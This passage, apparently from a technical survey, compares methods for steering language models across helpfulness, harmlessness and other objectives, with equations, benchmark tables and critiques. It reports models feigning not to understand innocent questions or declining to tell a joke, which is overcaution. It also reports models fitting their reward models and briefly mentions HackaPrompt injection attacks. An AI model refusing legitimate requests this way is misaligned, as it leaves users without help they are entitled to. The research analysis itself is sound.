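Each of the three conversion rules converts a given set of weights into the same requested scores, whatever the prompt. Yang and colleagues left adaptation to the context for future work. Liu and colleagues' method, Preference Orchestrator, addresses this by predicting weights from the prompt.

The predictor is a small network built on XLM-RoBERTa, an existing text-reading model. Its training data consists of pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. Reward models score the preferred response on every objective, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights:

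wₖ = exp(rₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

Here rₖ is the score on objective k, and τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone. The reasoning is that people preferred the response because it balanced the objectives well for that prompt, so its scores should reflect that balance.

Liu and colleagues use the same formula to label the data for fine-tuning the language model. The prompt contains weights instead of scores, so the system needs no conversion rule. The language model then generates new responses using the predicted weights, and these responses become further training data. When using the model, people can set their own weights or accept the predicted ones.

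But the formula computes weights from a response's scores, which don't show how much the user cares about each objective. C scores 5 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and with τ at 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues use, that one-point lead gives helpfulness more than 99.9% of the weight. Yet C is also the best answer for someone who weights the objectives equally. The result also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score wouldn't change how the answers rank on harmlessness, but it would move almost all the weight to harmlessness. Finally, the formula keeps only the differences between scores, so a response that scores 2 and 1 gets the same label as C. These labels therefore can't distinguish good responses from bad ones, as the labels in Rewards-in-Context do.

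The method still performed well. On the assistant task with equal weights, Liu and colleagues report scores of 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for Rewards-in-Context. With humour as a third objective, the method scored higher than Rewards-in-Context on harmlessness (0.47 against 0.03) and humour (1.03 against 0.65), but slightly lower on helpfulness (1.28 against 1.31). These comparisons used the same weights for every prompt, so they show that the new training procedure helped but don't show that users benefit from prompt-specific weights.

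A separate reinforcement learning experiment is a more direct test. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, with rewards for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. One version weighted these rewards equally throughout, and the other used the predicted weights. GPT-4o judged the answers on three benchmarks of general ability.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning only | Equal weights | Predicted weights |
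|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length (%) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 48.5 | 44.2 | 63.5 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.71 | 7.20 | 7.93 |

Predicted weights beat equal weights on all three benchmarks, but the equal-weight model was a weak baseline. On two of the benchmarks, it did worse than a model with no reinforcement learning. The best single-objective method that Liu and colleagues tested reached 62.0% on Arena-Hard, only 1.5 points below predicted weights.

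Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem that predicted weights beat fixed ones, but it doesn't establish this. The theorem gives a lower bound on how far each approach falls short of the best possible model. Only the bound for predicted weights shrinks to zero as the predictor gets more training data, but a shortfall with a lower bound of zero can still be any size.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu et al.), a later paper by some of the same researchers, compared different sources of weights for the stage in which the model trains on its own responses. Softmax weights computed directly from reward scores did worse than random ones. This casts doubt on the targets that Preference Orchestrator's predictor learns from, though it doesn't test the predictor itself, which estimates the weights from the prompt. Xu and colleagues keep the softmax weights only as a weak guide. They train the predictor and the language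 model in alternation, adjusting the predictor towards weights that make the language model's high-scoring responses more probable.

Even an accurate predictor would learn what the people who labelled the data tended to prefer for a given prompt, so the nurse and the distressed teenager who type the same question about a drug would get the same weights. Predicted weights are best used as a default that users can change. He and colleagues and Lee and colleagues trained models that take weights directly as input, so with these models, weights that users set themselves don't need to be converted into scores.

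## Further training near the best trade-offs

The conversion rules that work best set high scores for several objectives at once, but few training responses have such scores. If two normalised scores were independent and normally distributed, only about 80 of the 160,000 Anthropic responses would be at least two standard deviations above average on both. The number is probably lower for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two conflict.

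Developers can fill this gap by having the model generate new responses and training it on them. They can also replace imitation with training that favours better responses, which brings the method closer to RLHF.

### Training on the model's own responses

Yang and colleagues follow the initial fine-tuning with an *online stage*, in which the model generates part of its own training data. Each round has four steps:

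1. Choose 20,000 training prompts at random. In each one, request the maximum score on every objective except one, and a random score on the remaining objective.
2. Generate a response to each prompt.
3. Score the responses with the reward models, and replace the requested scores in the prompts with the obtained ones.
4. Filter the responses, add some of the original data, and fine-tune the model for another 4,000 steps.

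If scores range from −4 to 4, a prompt might request 4 for helpfulness and −1.2 for harmlessness. With two objectives, the p = ∞ conversion rule always produces requests with at least one score at the maximum, so the new data covers the requests that users' weights will generate. The match is weaker with three objectives, because weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 produce only one maximum request, while the online stage always makes at least two.

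The relabelling in step 3 matters because the model often misses its target scores. Suppose the targets for the painkiller question are 5 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model refuses to answer. The refusal enters the training data with its real scores, 1 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. If it were labelled 5 for both, the model would learn to refuse whenever a user wanted an answer that was both helpful and harmless. Yang and colleagues compare the relabelling to hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning technique that replaces the goal an agent was pursuing with the one it reached.

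The filter is lenient because it drops a response only if its score is at or below the 0.7 quantile, the value that 70% of responses don't exceed, on every objective. With two independent objectives, it drops 49% of responses (0.7 × 0.7) and keeps 51%. With three, it keeps 66%. It also keeps more responses when objectives conflict. If no response were in the top 30% on both of two objectives, it would keep 60%. Yang and colleagues use the same filter to select the original responses they mix in, which are half as numerous as the new ones.

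Yang and colleagues' graphs show that the initial fine-tuning already produces a considerable front and that the online rounds push it further out. Most of the improvement came from training on new responses without a filter, and filtering them added only a little. This makes sense because a poor response with an accurate label does little damage. Mixing in original data made no significant difference, though the team suggests it can keep the model from drifting too far.

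Further training seems to help partly because models learn less reliably from rare examples, so they benefit from seeing more of them. Bayes' rule suggests that a model that had learned the labelled data perfectly would gain nothing from more examples at scores it already handled. For instance, if it always gave answer C for scores of 5 and 4, extra copies of C with those scores would change nothing. Random sampling also sometimes produces a response with better scores than any in the original data for that prompt, which extends the range of responses the model can imitate.

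Each online round took 49.6 GPU hours, almost as much as the 54 hours for the initial fine-tuning. A round has a fifth as many training steps, so training would take about 11 hours if each step took as long. Generating and scoring the responses probably took most of the rest. The team ran two rounds for helpfulness and harmlessness and for one pair of summary objectives. For the other tasks, including those with humour, they found the initial fine-tuning good enough.

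### Bootstrapping in SteerLM

Dong and colleagues added a similar round to SteerLM and called it bootstrapping. They collected the combinations of attribute scores in their training data that had the maximum quality score of 9. They then paired training prompts with randomly chosen combinations from this set and sampled several responses to each. The attribute prediction model scored these responses, and the team used the responses and their scores for a second round of score-conditioned fine-tuning.

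This procedure requests only combinations of scores that some real response achieved, so the model has less need to extrapolate than in Rewards-in-Context. But only quality has to be at its maximum, so the list can include combinations with low helpfulness or high toxicity. The procedure therefore doesn't specifically look for good trade-offs.

Bootstrapping raised SteerLM's result from 103.7% to 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's score. GPT-4 scored each of 80 answers out of 10, so the gain is about 0.04 points per answer, the smallest in the team's ablation. One reason may be that 3,400 of SteerLM's human-labelled samples already had the top quality score, so there was less of a shortage to fix. The test used the same request throughout, so it can't show whether bootstrapping made the model follow other requests more closely.

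### Rewarding a direction instead of a score

Both methods still let users request scores that no response can achieve. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking SteerLM for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that is maximally helpful but extremely short. If no such summary exists, the output is hard to predict.

Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, puts a direction in the prompt instead. For two objectives, the direction is a pair of numbers v₁ and v₂ whose squares sum to one, and the reward for a response with scores r₁ and r₂ is

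R = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂

This resembles a weighted sum, but the numbers can be negative. A user who wants helpful but short answers could choose 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. For any direction, at least one of the responses a model can produce has the highest reward in that direction, so every direction is possible to follow.

In each training round, the model generates several responses for each prompt and direction. The system keeps the response with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it, with the direction in the prompt. This is best-of-n sampling used to select training data instead of the answer a user sees.

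The toy example shows how quickly this can work. When the numbers for helpfulness and harmlessness are equal and positive, answer C has the highest reward. The untuned model gives C 10% of the time, but at least one of 16 draws is C 81% of the time. A model that imitated the selected responses perfectly would therefore give C 81% of the time after one round and almost always after two. Rewards-in-Context can only give the model more exposure to high-scoring responses, whereas this procedure directly trains it to favor them.

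Wang and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, an open model, with helpfulness and verbosity as the objectives. They trained their reward model on human and GPT-4 ratings, following an improved recipe from the SteerLM team. Helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together, so the researchers saw no need to reward length as well. They sampled directions ranging from helpfulness alone to equal weight on more helpfulness and less verbosity.

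The starting model couldn't follow preferences given in a prompt, so the team first trained a SteerLM model to generate data for the first round. In each of the next three rounds, they sampled five directions per prompt and 16 responses per direction, and kept one in 16. They alternated between two halves of the UltraFeedback prompts so the model generating responses had not just been trained on the same prompts. Each round also restarted from the original fine-tuned model and included about 15% original responses to limit forgetting.

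On 2,000 validation prompts, the method had a better front than SteerLM after the first round, and every later round improved it. It also beat Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with direct preference optimisation on the same dataset. But the reward model that measured these improvements had also selected the training data. When GPT-4 Turbo judged answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, the method still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with Zephyr-β. Wang and colleagues suggest that their model had learned to give answers that their reward model scores highly, which aren't always the answers GPT-4 Turbo rates highly.

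Each round took about 60 GPU hours, so all four took about 240. Sampling 80 responses for each of roughly 32,000 prompts would produce about 2.5 million responses per round, compared with 20,000 in Rewards-in-Context. The SteerLM baseline had no comparable extra training, so comparing against it doesn't separate the benefit of using directions from the benefit of generating and selecting so much new data.

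### Ranking pairs by distance from the request

Guo and colleagues keep requested scores in the prompt but use direct preference optimisation for the second stage of Controllable Preference Optimization. The model doesn't generate new responses. Each prompt in their data already has four rated responses from different models, and the team attaches a request to the prompt and ranks the responses by

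R = Σᵢ ωᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ = −λᵢ|pᵢ − cᵢ| if the prompt requests a score for objective i, and gᵢ = pᵢ if it doesn't.

Here pᵢ is the response's rating on objective i, cᵢ is the requested score, ωᵢ is the objective's weight, and λᵢ controls how much missing the requested score counts. For a requested objective, the best response is the one whose rating is closest to the requested score, even if another response has a higher rating. For the other objectives, a higher rating is always better.

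The loss for a pair in which response y₁ ranks above y₂ is

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₁ | c, x)/π₀(y₁ | c, x)] − β log[π(y₂ | c, x)/π₀(y₂ | c, x)])

where x is the prompt, c is the request, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model from the first stage. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how closely the model stays to π₀. This is the standard loss for direct preference optimisation with the requested scores added to the prompt.

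The ranking addresses a weakness of the first stage. If the prompt requests only helpfulness 5 for the painkiller question, a model that imitates the toy data gives D, the full answer without warnings, twice as often as C. With equal weights on the two objectives and λ at 0.5, the second-stage ranking is:

| Response | Distance from helpfulness 5 | Harmlessness | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
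| B: cautious partial answer | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| C: full answer with warnings | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| D: full answer without warnings | 0 | 2 | 1 |

C now ranks first, because harmlessness counts even though the user didn't mention it. D ranks below the refusal, which is odd for a user who asked for maximum helpfulness. Raising λ to 1 would put D above the refusal, because the refusal would score 0.5 and D would still score 1. In Guo and colleagues' tests, raising λ improved control, but response quality rose at first and then fell. They found a good balance at λ = 0.4.

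The finished model doesn't always protect unmentioned objectives, as its advice on hiding money showed. The training data may explain this. The detailed ratings for helpfulness and honesty come from UltraFeedback, which has no safety data, so few pairs, if any, could teach the model to satisfy a request for helpfulness while avoiding harm.

Guo and colleagues compared the first stage alone with the first stage followed by either ordinary direct preference optimisation or their own second stage. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the average rating at the lowest requested score, then at the highest.

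| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 4.48, 6.63 | 8.02, 8.54 | 5.1, 6.3 |
| First stage, then ordinary preference optimisation | 6.46, 6.83 | 8.30, 8.78 | 7.5, 7.2 |
| Both stages of Controllable Preference Optimization | 1.29, 6.92 | 5.36, 8.80 | 1.56, 7.64 |

Ordinary preference optimisation nearly removes the user's control. It trains the model to favour the better response whatever score the prompt specifies, so the model learns to ignore the score. The controllable version keeps the scores meaningful because a low requested score can reverse which response in a pair is preferred.

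At the highest requested score, however, the two versions score almost the same on helpfulness and honesty. Most of the extra range comes from worse responses when low scores are requested. This shows that the model follows the labels, but few users want an answer that scores 1.29 for helpfulness. The clearest benefit at the highest requested score is in harmlessness, where the controllable version scores 7.64, compared with 7.2 for ordinary preference optimisation and 6.3 for the first stage alone.

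Guo and colleagues don't give the training time in GPU hours. The first stage makes three passes through 114,000 examples, and the second makes three passes through 120,000 pairs, or 240,000 responses per pass. The second stage therefore probably takes at least twice as much compute as the first, though it doesn't require generating new responses.

### Learning from weights in the prompt

The prompt can also contain objective weights instead of requested scores. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MO-ODPO, which uses this approach. According to Lee and colleagues, training starts by drawing random weights and writing them into the prompt. The model then generates two responses, and the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards becomes the preferred response for direct preference optimisation.

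The model can learn to follow the weights only from pairs of responses whose ranking depends on them. If it generates B and C for the painkiller question, C ranks higher under any weights. If it generates the refusal and C, the ranking depends on whether the weight on helpfulness is below or above 0.2. A model that gives similar responses under all weights therefore gets little information about how its responses should vary.

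Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They tested several learning rates and ways of sampling weights, but the model gave nearly the same trade-off whatever the weights. More training improved the responses slightly but didn't widen the range of trade-offs. Gupta and colleagues did get a range of trade-offs, using a larger model, training it for longer and updating all its parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. Lee and colleagues have a competing method, but their failed reproduction suggests that MO-ODPO may need more training than a small project can provide.

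That competing method, MAESTRO, uses reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation, a common choice for RLHF. Its prompts give the weights as percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. The reward for a response is the weighted sum of its scores. Training depends on how much rewards differ as well as which is higher.

MAESTRO's main new idea is about which weights to train on. Both methods draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of numbers that sum to one. With two objectives, it has two parameters, α₁ and α₂. If both are 1, all weightings are equally likely. Raising both equally favours balanced weights, and lowering both equally favours extreme ones. Gupta and colleagues fixed these parameters before training, and the best value differed between their two benchmarks.

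Lee and colleagues instead adjust the parameters during training so that the model sees more of the weights on which it does badly. The objective is

max over θ, min over α, of E[w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …]

where θ is the model's parameters, the weights w come from the Dirichlet distribution with parameters α, and the expectation is over prompts, weights and responses. Each round first generates eight responses under weights from the current distribution. From these it estimates gᵢ, the rate at which the average reward rises with αᵢ, and updates

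αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−ηgᵢ)

where η sets the size of the step. If raising αᵢ would increase the reward, the update lowers it, which moves the distribution towards weights with lower rewards. The model then trains on 64 responses under weights from the new distribution. For the update to α, the method replaces each reward with a smoothed version of its rank among the eight responses, so that an objective with large numbers doesn't dominate.

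The reward for some weights can be low even when more training on them wouldn't help. In the toy example, the best possible weighted sum is 5 when all the weight is on one objective, but only 4.2 when the weight on helpfulness is 0.2. A model that always chose the best answer would still get its lowest reward at 0.2. An adversary that selected weights only by low reward would therefore keep selecting that weighting, even though training couldn't raise the reward any further.

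Adjusting the distribution still worked better in the experiments. Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with three fixed Dirichlet distributions on the Anthropic data. It improved modestly on the best fixed distribution for harmlessness and helpfulness, and much more for humour and helpfulness. The fixed distribution that worked best for the first pair worked worst for the second. The adversary therefore mainly saves developers from guessing the right distribution.

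MAESTRO clearly beat Rewards-in-Context on BeaverTails for harmlessness and helpfulness. Its lead was even larger for humour and helpfulness, with an average weighted score of 1.51 against 0.90. On Reddit summaries, it averaged 0.60 against 0.33, but Panacea, which builds the weights into the model's layers, and Bone Soups, a variant of model averaging, did better. At its worst weighting on summaries, MAESTRO was slightly behind Rewards-in-Context, with −0.28 against −0.24.

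Lee and colleagues also rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while the Rewards-in-Context front collapsed. They conclude that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the original reward models instead of the qualities those models were meant to measure. This is surprising because reinforcement learning optimises reward-model scores more directly. The test would be worth repeating with other reward models.

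MAESTRO was also cheaper to train in their comparison, which reverses the original cost argument for supervised fine-tuning:

| Method | GPU hours, Yang and colleagues | GPU hours, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reinforcement learning run per weighting | 1,477.1 (5 runs) | 101.94 (11 runs) |
| Rewarded soups | 622.7 | 18.53 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 153.2 | 20.12 |
| MAESTRO | not tested | 8.95 |

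The two teams used different GPUs and datasets, so the columns aren't directly comparable. But the methods' relative times also differed. A single reinforcement learning run took about twice as long as Rewards-in-Context in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but less than half as long in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

The size of the dataset probably explains much of the change. Lee and colleagues kept the 20,000 initial training steps that Yang and colleagues had used on 160,000 examples. If they also kept the batch size of eight, Rewards-in-Context went through the 30,000 BeaverTails training examples more than five times before its online stage, while MAESTRO went through them once. With a shorter schedule, Rewards-in-Context might have used as little compute as MAESTRO, but it would still have needed higher scores to match it.

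## How closely outputs follow the requested scores

A high weighted reward, such as MAESTRO's on BeaverTails, doesn't prove that a model follows its prompt. A model can write better responses than its rivals even if those responses barely change with the request. Measuring control therefore takes three tests:

- Response: the obtained score rises when the requested score rises.
- Side effects: other qualities stay the same when only one requested score changes.
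- Front: at a given level of one objective, the model does better on the others than competing methods do.

Most experiments report averages over many prompts, and an average can match the requested score even when no response does. Suppose the requested helpfulness for the painkiller prompt is 3, and the model refuses half the time, scoring 1, and gives the full answer with warnings the other half, scoring 5. The average helpfulness is 3, but each response is off by 2.

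*Hypervolume*, the usual measure of a front, can also be misleading. With two objectives, it is the area of all score combinations, down to a fixed reference point, that some point on the front equals or beats on both objectives. Measured from zero, the toy front of A (1 and 5) and C (5 and 4) has a hypervolume of 21. A faulty model that gave A to users who wanted helpfulness and C to users who wanted harmlessness would have the same hypervolume. The weighted sums that Lee and colleagues report would reveal the fault, because a user with all the weight on helpfulness would get 1 instead of 5.

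### Raising one score at a time

Requesting a higher score from the single-score models that Yang and colleagues trained led to higher scores on average. Guo and colleagues tested Controllable Preference Optimization in more detail, requesting every level from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings run from 1 to 10.

| Requested score | Helpfulness, first stage only | Helpfulness, both stages | Honesty, first stage only | Honesty, both stages |
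|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 1.29 | 8.02 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 2.12 | 8.02 | 6.86 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 5.33 | 7.96 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.87 | 8.26 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.92 | 8.54 | 8.80 |

Helpfulness rises with each step in the requested score, but very unevenly. After both stages, raising the request from 2 to 3 adds 3.21 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.05. Honesty falls slightly between 2 and 3, and after the first stage alone it hardly changes with requests below 4. A user can therefore rely on a large change in the request to shift the output, but not on a change of one level. Because the ratings and the requests use different scales, the table can show whether ratings rise with the request but not whether they match it.

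Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM's toxicity setting on 100 conversations with the worst rating from a set in which people had tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour. SteerLM responded to the opening turns, and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the responses from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.063 at setting 0 to 0.086 at setting 3, 0.096 at setting 6 and 0.104 at setting 9. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 0.066.

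More than half of the increase comes between settings 0 and 3, so this scale is uneven too. The average is low even at the maximum setting, and it doesn't show whether most responses became slightly more toxic or a few became much more toxic. One advantage of this test over many others in the field is that Perspective API played no part in labelling SteerLM's training data, so the rise can't come from the model learning the quirks of its grader.

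### Side effects on other qualities

The toxicity test measured only toxicity, so it can't show whether the responses also became less helpful. An informal test of SteerLM's humour setting suggests that such side effects occur. When asked for a joke, the model told one at setting 9, but at 6 or lower it replied that it didn't know any. Dong and colleagues present this as useful for a chatbot with a formal persona, but it also makes the model less helpful, because the user asked for a joke and the model could have told one.

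The main results for Controllable Preference Optimization are a much better test of side effects. Guo and colleagues put a single requested score in the prompt and measured all three qualities: helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions; honesty on HaluEval 2.0, which tests for made-up facts; and harmlessness on 200 attack prompts from the HackaPrompt competition.

| Score in the prompt | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
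|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

Requesting harmlessness lowers helpfulness by about 3 points on ordinary questions, where there is little or no harm to avoid. Requesting helpfulness lowers harmlessness by almost 4 points. Bayes' rule predicts effects like these. If the responses labelled harmless in the training data are often refusals, a request for harmlessness makes refusals more likely even when the question is innocent.

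Rewards-in-Context gives examples of responses with all the weight on harmlessness. When one user wanted more pranks to play with a pen, the model said that it didn't understand and asked to hear more. Another user wanted to get a job as a bank teller under a fake identity, and the model asked what a fake identity was. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that responses at this setting are harmless but not necessarily helpful.

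Such evasion doesn't always make a response safer. A third user asked whether it was appropriate to use a slur for disabled people as an insult. At equal weights, the model clearly answered no and explained why. With all the weight on harmlessness, it claimed not to understand the question. Most people would probably consider the clear answer less harmful as well as more helpful. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model said the slur was sometimes appropriate. The conversion rule may partly explain this, because it turns a harmlessness weight of zero into a request for the lowest harmlessness score.

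In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), Chang and colleagues studied the same problem in general-purpose models. They asked models to rewrite texts to reach targets for attributes such as reading difficulty, then compared the change in each attribute with the change the user wanted. They distinguish *miscalibration*, in which a model overshoots the target, from side effects on attributes the user wanted to leave alone. Side effects persisted even in strong models, and reinforcement learning did not eliminate them. The study used ordinary prompts, so it doesn't measure how well score-conditioned fine-tuning works, but it suggests that a more capable base model won't solve the problem by itself.

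### The headline result of Controllable Preference Optimization

Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 for their method across the three benchmarks. This average combines the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scores from three separate runs, each prompted for the quality being scored, and no single request achieved it. The strongest baseline trained on the same data was Curry-DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that trains on the objectives in separate rounds. It averaged 6.71 while behaving the same way on every benchmark. When the controllable model is given the same request on all three benchmarks, it ties with Curry-DPO if the request is for honesty and does worse if the request is for helpfulness or harmlessness.

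Changing the requested scores for each benchmark is still a legitimate use of a controllable model. Having several settings to choose from doesn't fully explain the gain, since choosing the best baseline trained on the same data for each benchmark gives an average of only 6.75. However, using Mistral-7B-Instruct for the first two benchmarks and Llama 2 Chat for the attacks gives 7.66. Both are open models of about the same size, though their training data was different. An operator who knows what kind of user request to expect could therefore do about as well by switching between existing models.

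In practice, the operator often won't know. Someone who attacks a model won't add a request for harmlessness, and an operator who could recognise the attack could block it. A more useful result would be the score for a prompt that requests 5 for all three qualities. The training data includes prompts with three scores, so the model should be able to handle such a request, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

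It is also unclear how much of the 7.69 comes from controllability. A separate experiment requested each level in turn. At the highest requests, the full method averaged 7.79 across the three qualities, and ordinary preference optimisation after the first stage averaged 7.60. The latter still averaged 7.42 at the lowest requests, because its responses hardly depend on the scores. Both of its averages are far above the 6.38 that ordinary preference optimisation without the first stage reached in the main comparison. The first stage may therefore explain most of the improvement, even if the model later loses the ability to follow the scores.

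These comparisons need some caution because the two experiments don't agree closely, with the first-stage model scoring 5.18 for harmlessness in one and 6.3 in the other. The harmlessness grading is also odd because GPT-4 is instructed to count the output "I have been PWNED" as harmless, even though HackaPrompt's contestants were trying to make a model produce it. The words do no damage, but producing them shows that a contestant has overridden the model's instructions. Human graders gave the method a similar average of 7.56, which supports GPT-4's ratings but doesn't show whether the requests were well chosen.

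### The fronts of Rewards-in-Context

Yang and colleagues focused on the third test. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic data for pairs of objectives chosen from harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. For the summary task, they used 14,900 Reddit posts and paired a reward model for faithfulness to the post with one of two reward models for human preference. They generated responses to 2,000 test prompts at each weighting and plotted the average scores.

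Rewards-in-Context offered better trade-offs than rewarded soups and separate reinforcement learning runs on all four pairs, with its front lying outside theirs. Its training took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the five reinforcement learning runs and a quarter of those for rewarded soups. The method also worked with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, though the larger models generally did better.

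It is surprising that imitation beat reinforcement learning, which directly maximises the reward. In principle, training a separate model for each weighting should be hard to beat, because each model has only one balance to learn. Yang and colleagues offer a hypothesis based on the summary task. The base model already wrote faithful summaries, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning made them less faithful while improving the preference scores. Both reinforcement learning methods started from the fine-tuned model and never fully regained that faithfulness. Rewards-in-Context started from the base model, and its labels let users request faithfulness. If the hypothesis is right, part of the advantage comes from the starting point, and reinforcement learning might do better with a different one.

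The same reward models labelled the training data and scored the test responses. The comparison between methods is still reasonably fair, since reinforcement learning and rewarded soups also used these reward models for training. But a reward model can give high scores for features that people don't value, so the fronts measure human preference only indirectly. The test responses were also limited to 128 tokens for the assistant and 48 for summaries, so the results may not apply to long answers.

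An experiment with images avoids part of this problem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on about 120,000 images labelled for beauty and compressed file size. A trained model scored beauty, but file size can be measured directly, without a reward model. On 1,000 test captions, more weight on beauty gave more detailed images that compressed less well, and more weight on compression had the opposite effect. The fine-tuned model could also beat the original on both measures. This is good evidence that score labels can control a real property of the output, though file size is much easier to define than helpfulness.

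### Correlated objectives

Rewards-in-Context failed on the two pairs of positively correlated scores, which were the scores of two similar reward models (correlation 0.60) and the length and reading difficulty of summaries (0.35). This is probably partly because correlated labels carry much of the same information. The second label then helps the model less in predicting the response, so training does less to make the model use both. Another probable factor is that the requests are very unusual when scores are correlated. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.60, responses that score 4 on the first objective average 2.4 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A user who puts all the weight on the first objective requests 4 and −4, and that −4 is eight standard deviations below the average. The gap is almost six standard deviations at a correlation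 of 0.35 and four when the scores are uncorrelated.

For the two similar reward models, the failure hardly matters, because few users would want a response that one scores high and the other scores low. It matters more for length and reading difficulty, because a user could sensibly ask for a short summary in difficult language, and a person could write one. A developer could replace the reading-difficulty label with the difference between the actual difficulty and the difficulty predicted from length. The labels would then be uncorrelated, but the training data would still contain few short, difficult summaries.

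### Requests the data doesn't cover

Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analysed how this kind of training depends on its data. They studied agents that learn from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given the current situation and the total reward that followed. To use such an agent, one requests a high total reward. They prove that its average reward comes close to the request under three conditions:

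- Coverage: from every starting situation, the recorded behaviour earns the requested reward with probability of at least α.
- Near-determinism: the chance that an action has an unexpected outcome is at most ε.
- Consistency: as the agent earns reward, the remaining request falls by the same amount.

With unlimited data and a model that learns it perfectly, the average shortfall is at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of actions in an episode. Because of the term ε/α, chance (ε) raises this limit most when the requested result is rare (small α). The agent may imitate actions that once earned a high reward by luck, because the data doesn't separate luck from skill.

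The toy example has the same problem when labels are unreliable. If raters overlook D's missing warnings one time in ten, as described earlier, a request for 5 and 4 produces D one time in six. If C made up only 1% of the data instead of 10%, the same request would produce D two times in three.

For text, the prompt is the starting situation and each token is an action. Two of the conditions are then largely met. Adding a token to a response always has the same result, and a reward model normally gives the same response the same score each time, so ε is close to zero. ε is higher when people provide the labels. Consistency holds automatically, because the response is scored only when it is complete and the request stays in the prompt until then.

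The theorem assumes coverage, meaning that the data contain responses with the requested score for every prompt. Real datasets don't meet this condition, because they have only a few responses per prompt and users ask questions that aren't in the data. The theorem also doesn't determine what happens when α is zero, as it is for a request of 5 and 5 in the toy example. Two different failures are plausible in that case. A model that mainly followed the helpfulness label might give D, while one that mainly followed the harmlessness label would refuse.

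Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that this kind of training has trouble combining the best parts of different episodes, which some other reinforcement learning methods can do. In the toy example, if C were missing from the data, the model would need to combine the full information in D with the caution in B. A language model might manage this because it has seen warnings attached to advice on many other subjects, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

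Requests above the training range rely on the same kind of generalisation. Yang and colleagues saw signs in their single-score test that the model could extrapolate to higher scores. Their main experiments also depended on this, because using equal weights meant requesting the maximum on both objectives. The good fronts suggest that the model responds to such requests with very good outputs, but they don't show that those outputs reach the requested scores.

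Gaps within the training range are easier to deal with. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a model to accept a number that sets how strongly it should avoid rare bad responses. The number is a share of responses, counted from the worst up, and training tries to raise the average reward within that share. In the toy example, harmlessness averages 4.0 over all responses but only 2 over the worst fifth, which consists entirely of D. They prove that the shortfall at an untrained setting is at most ε + 2Lh, where ε is the largest shortfall at the trained settings, h is the widest gap between neighbouring trained settings, and L is a constant that depends on the problem. Halving the gaps therefore halves the second term. The bound is for a model trained with reinforcement learning and applies only inside the training range.

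### Small changes to the numbers

Rewards-in-Context accepts scores to one decimal place, but a request for 1.3 probably won't produce a noticeably different response from a request for 1.2. Responses with neighbouring labels are nearly the same, so learning to tell the labels apart hardly reduces the training loss.

Even if a model responded correctly to the requested scores on average, a single user would hardly notice. Suppose that raising the request by 0.1 raised the average score by 0.1, and that individual responses varied around their average with a standard deviation of 1. A response to the higher request would then score higher than a response to the lower one only 53% of the time. Raising the request by a full point would increase this to 76%. A person couldn't detect the smaller change by reading two responses, though a test with 2,000 prompts could.

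Language models can be bad at comparing numbers, which *UC-MOA* gives as another reason for weak sensitivity and as part of its argument for replacing scores with special tokens. The paper's example is a model that can't tell whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. This example doesn't quite fit Rewards-in-Context, whose scores all have one decimal place and rarely go beyond 4. A model could also make mistakes in explicit comparisons and still learn from fine-tuning what each number means.

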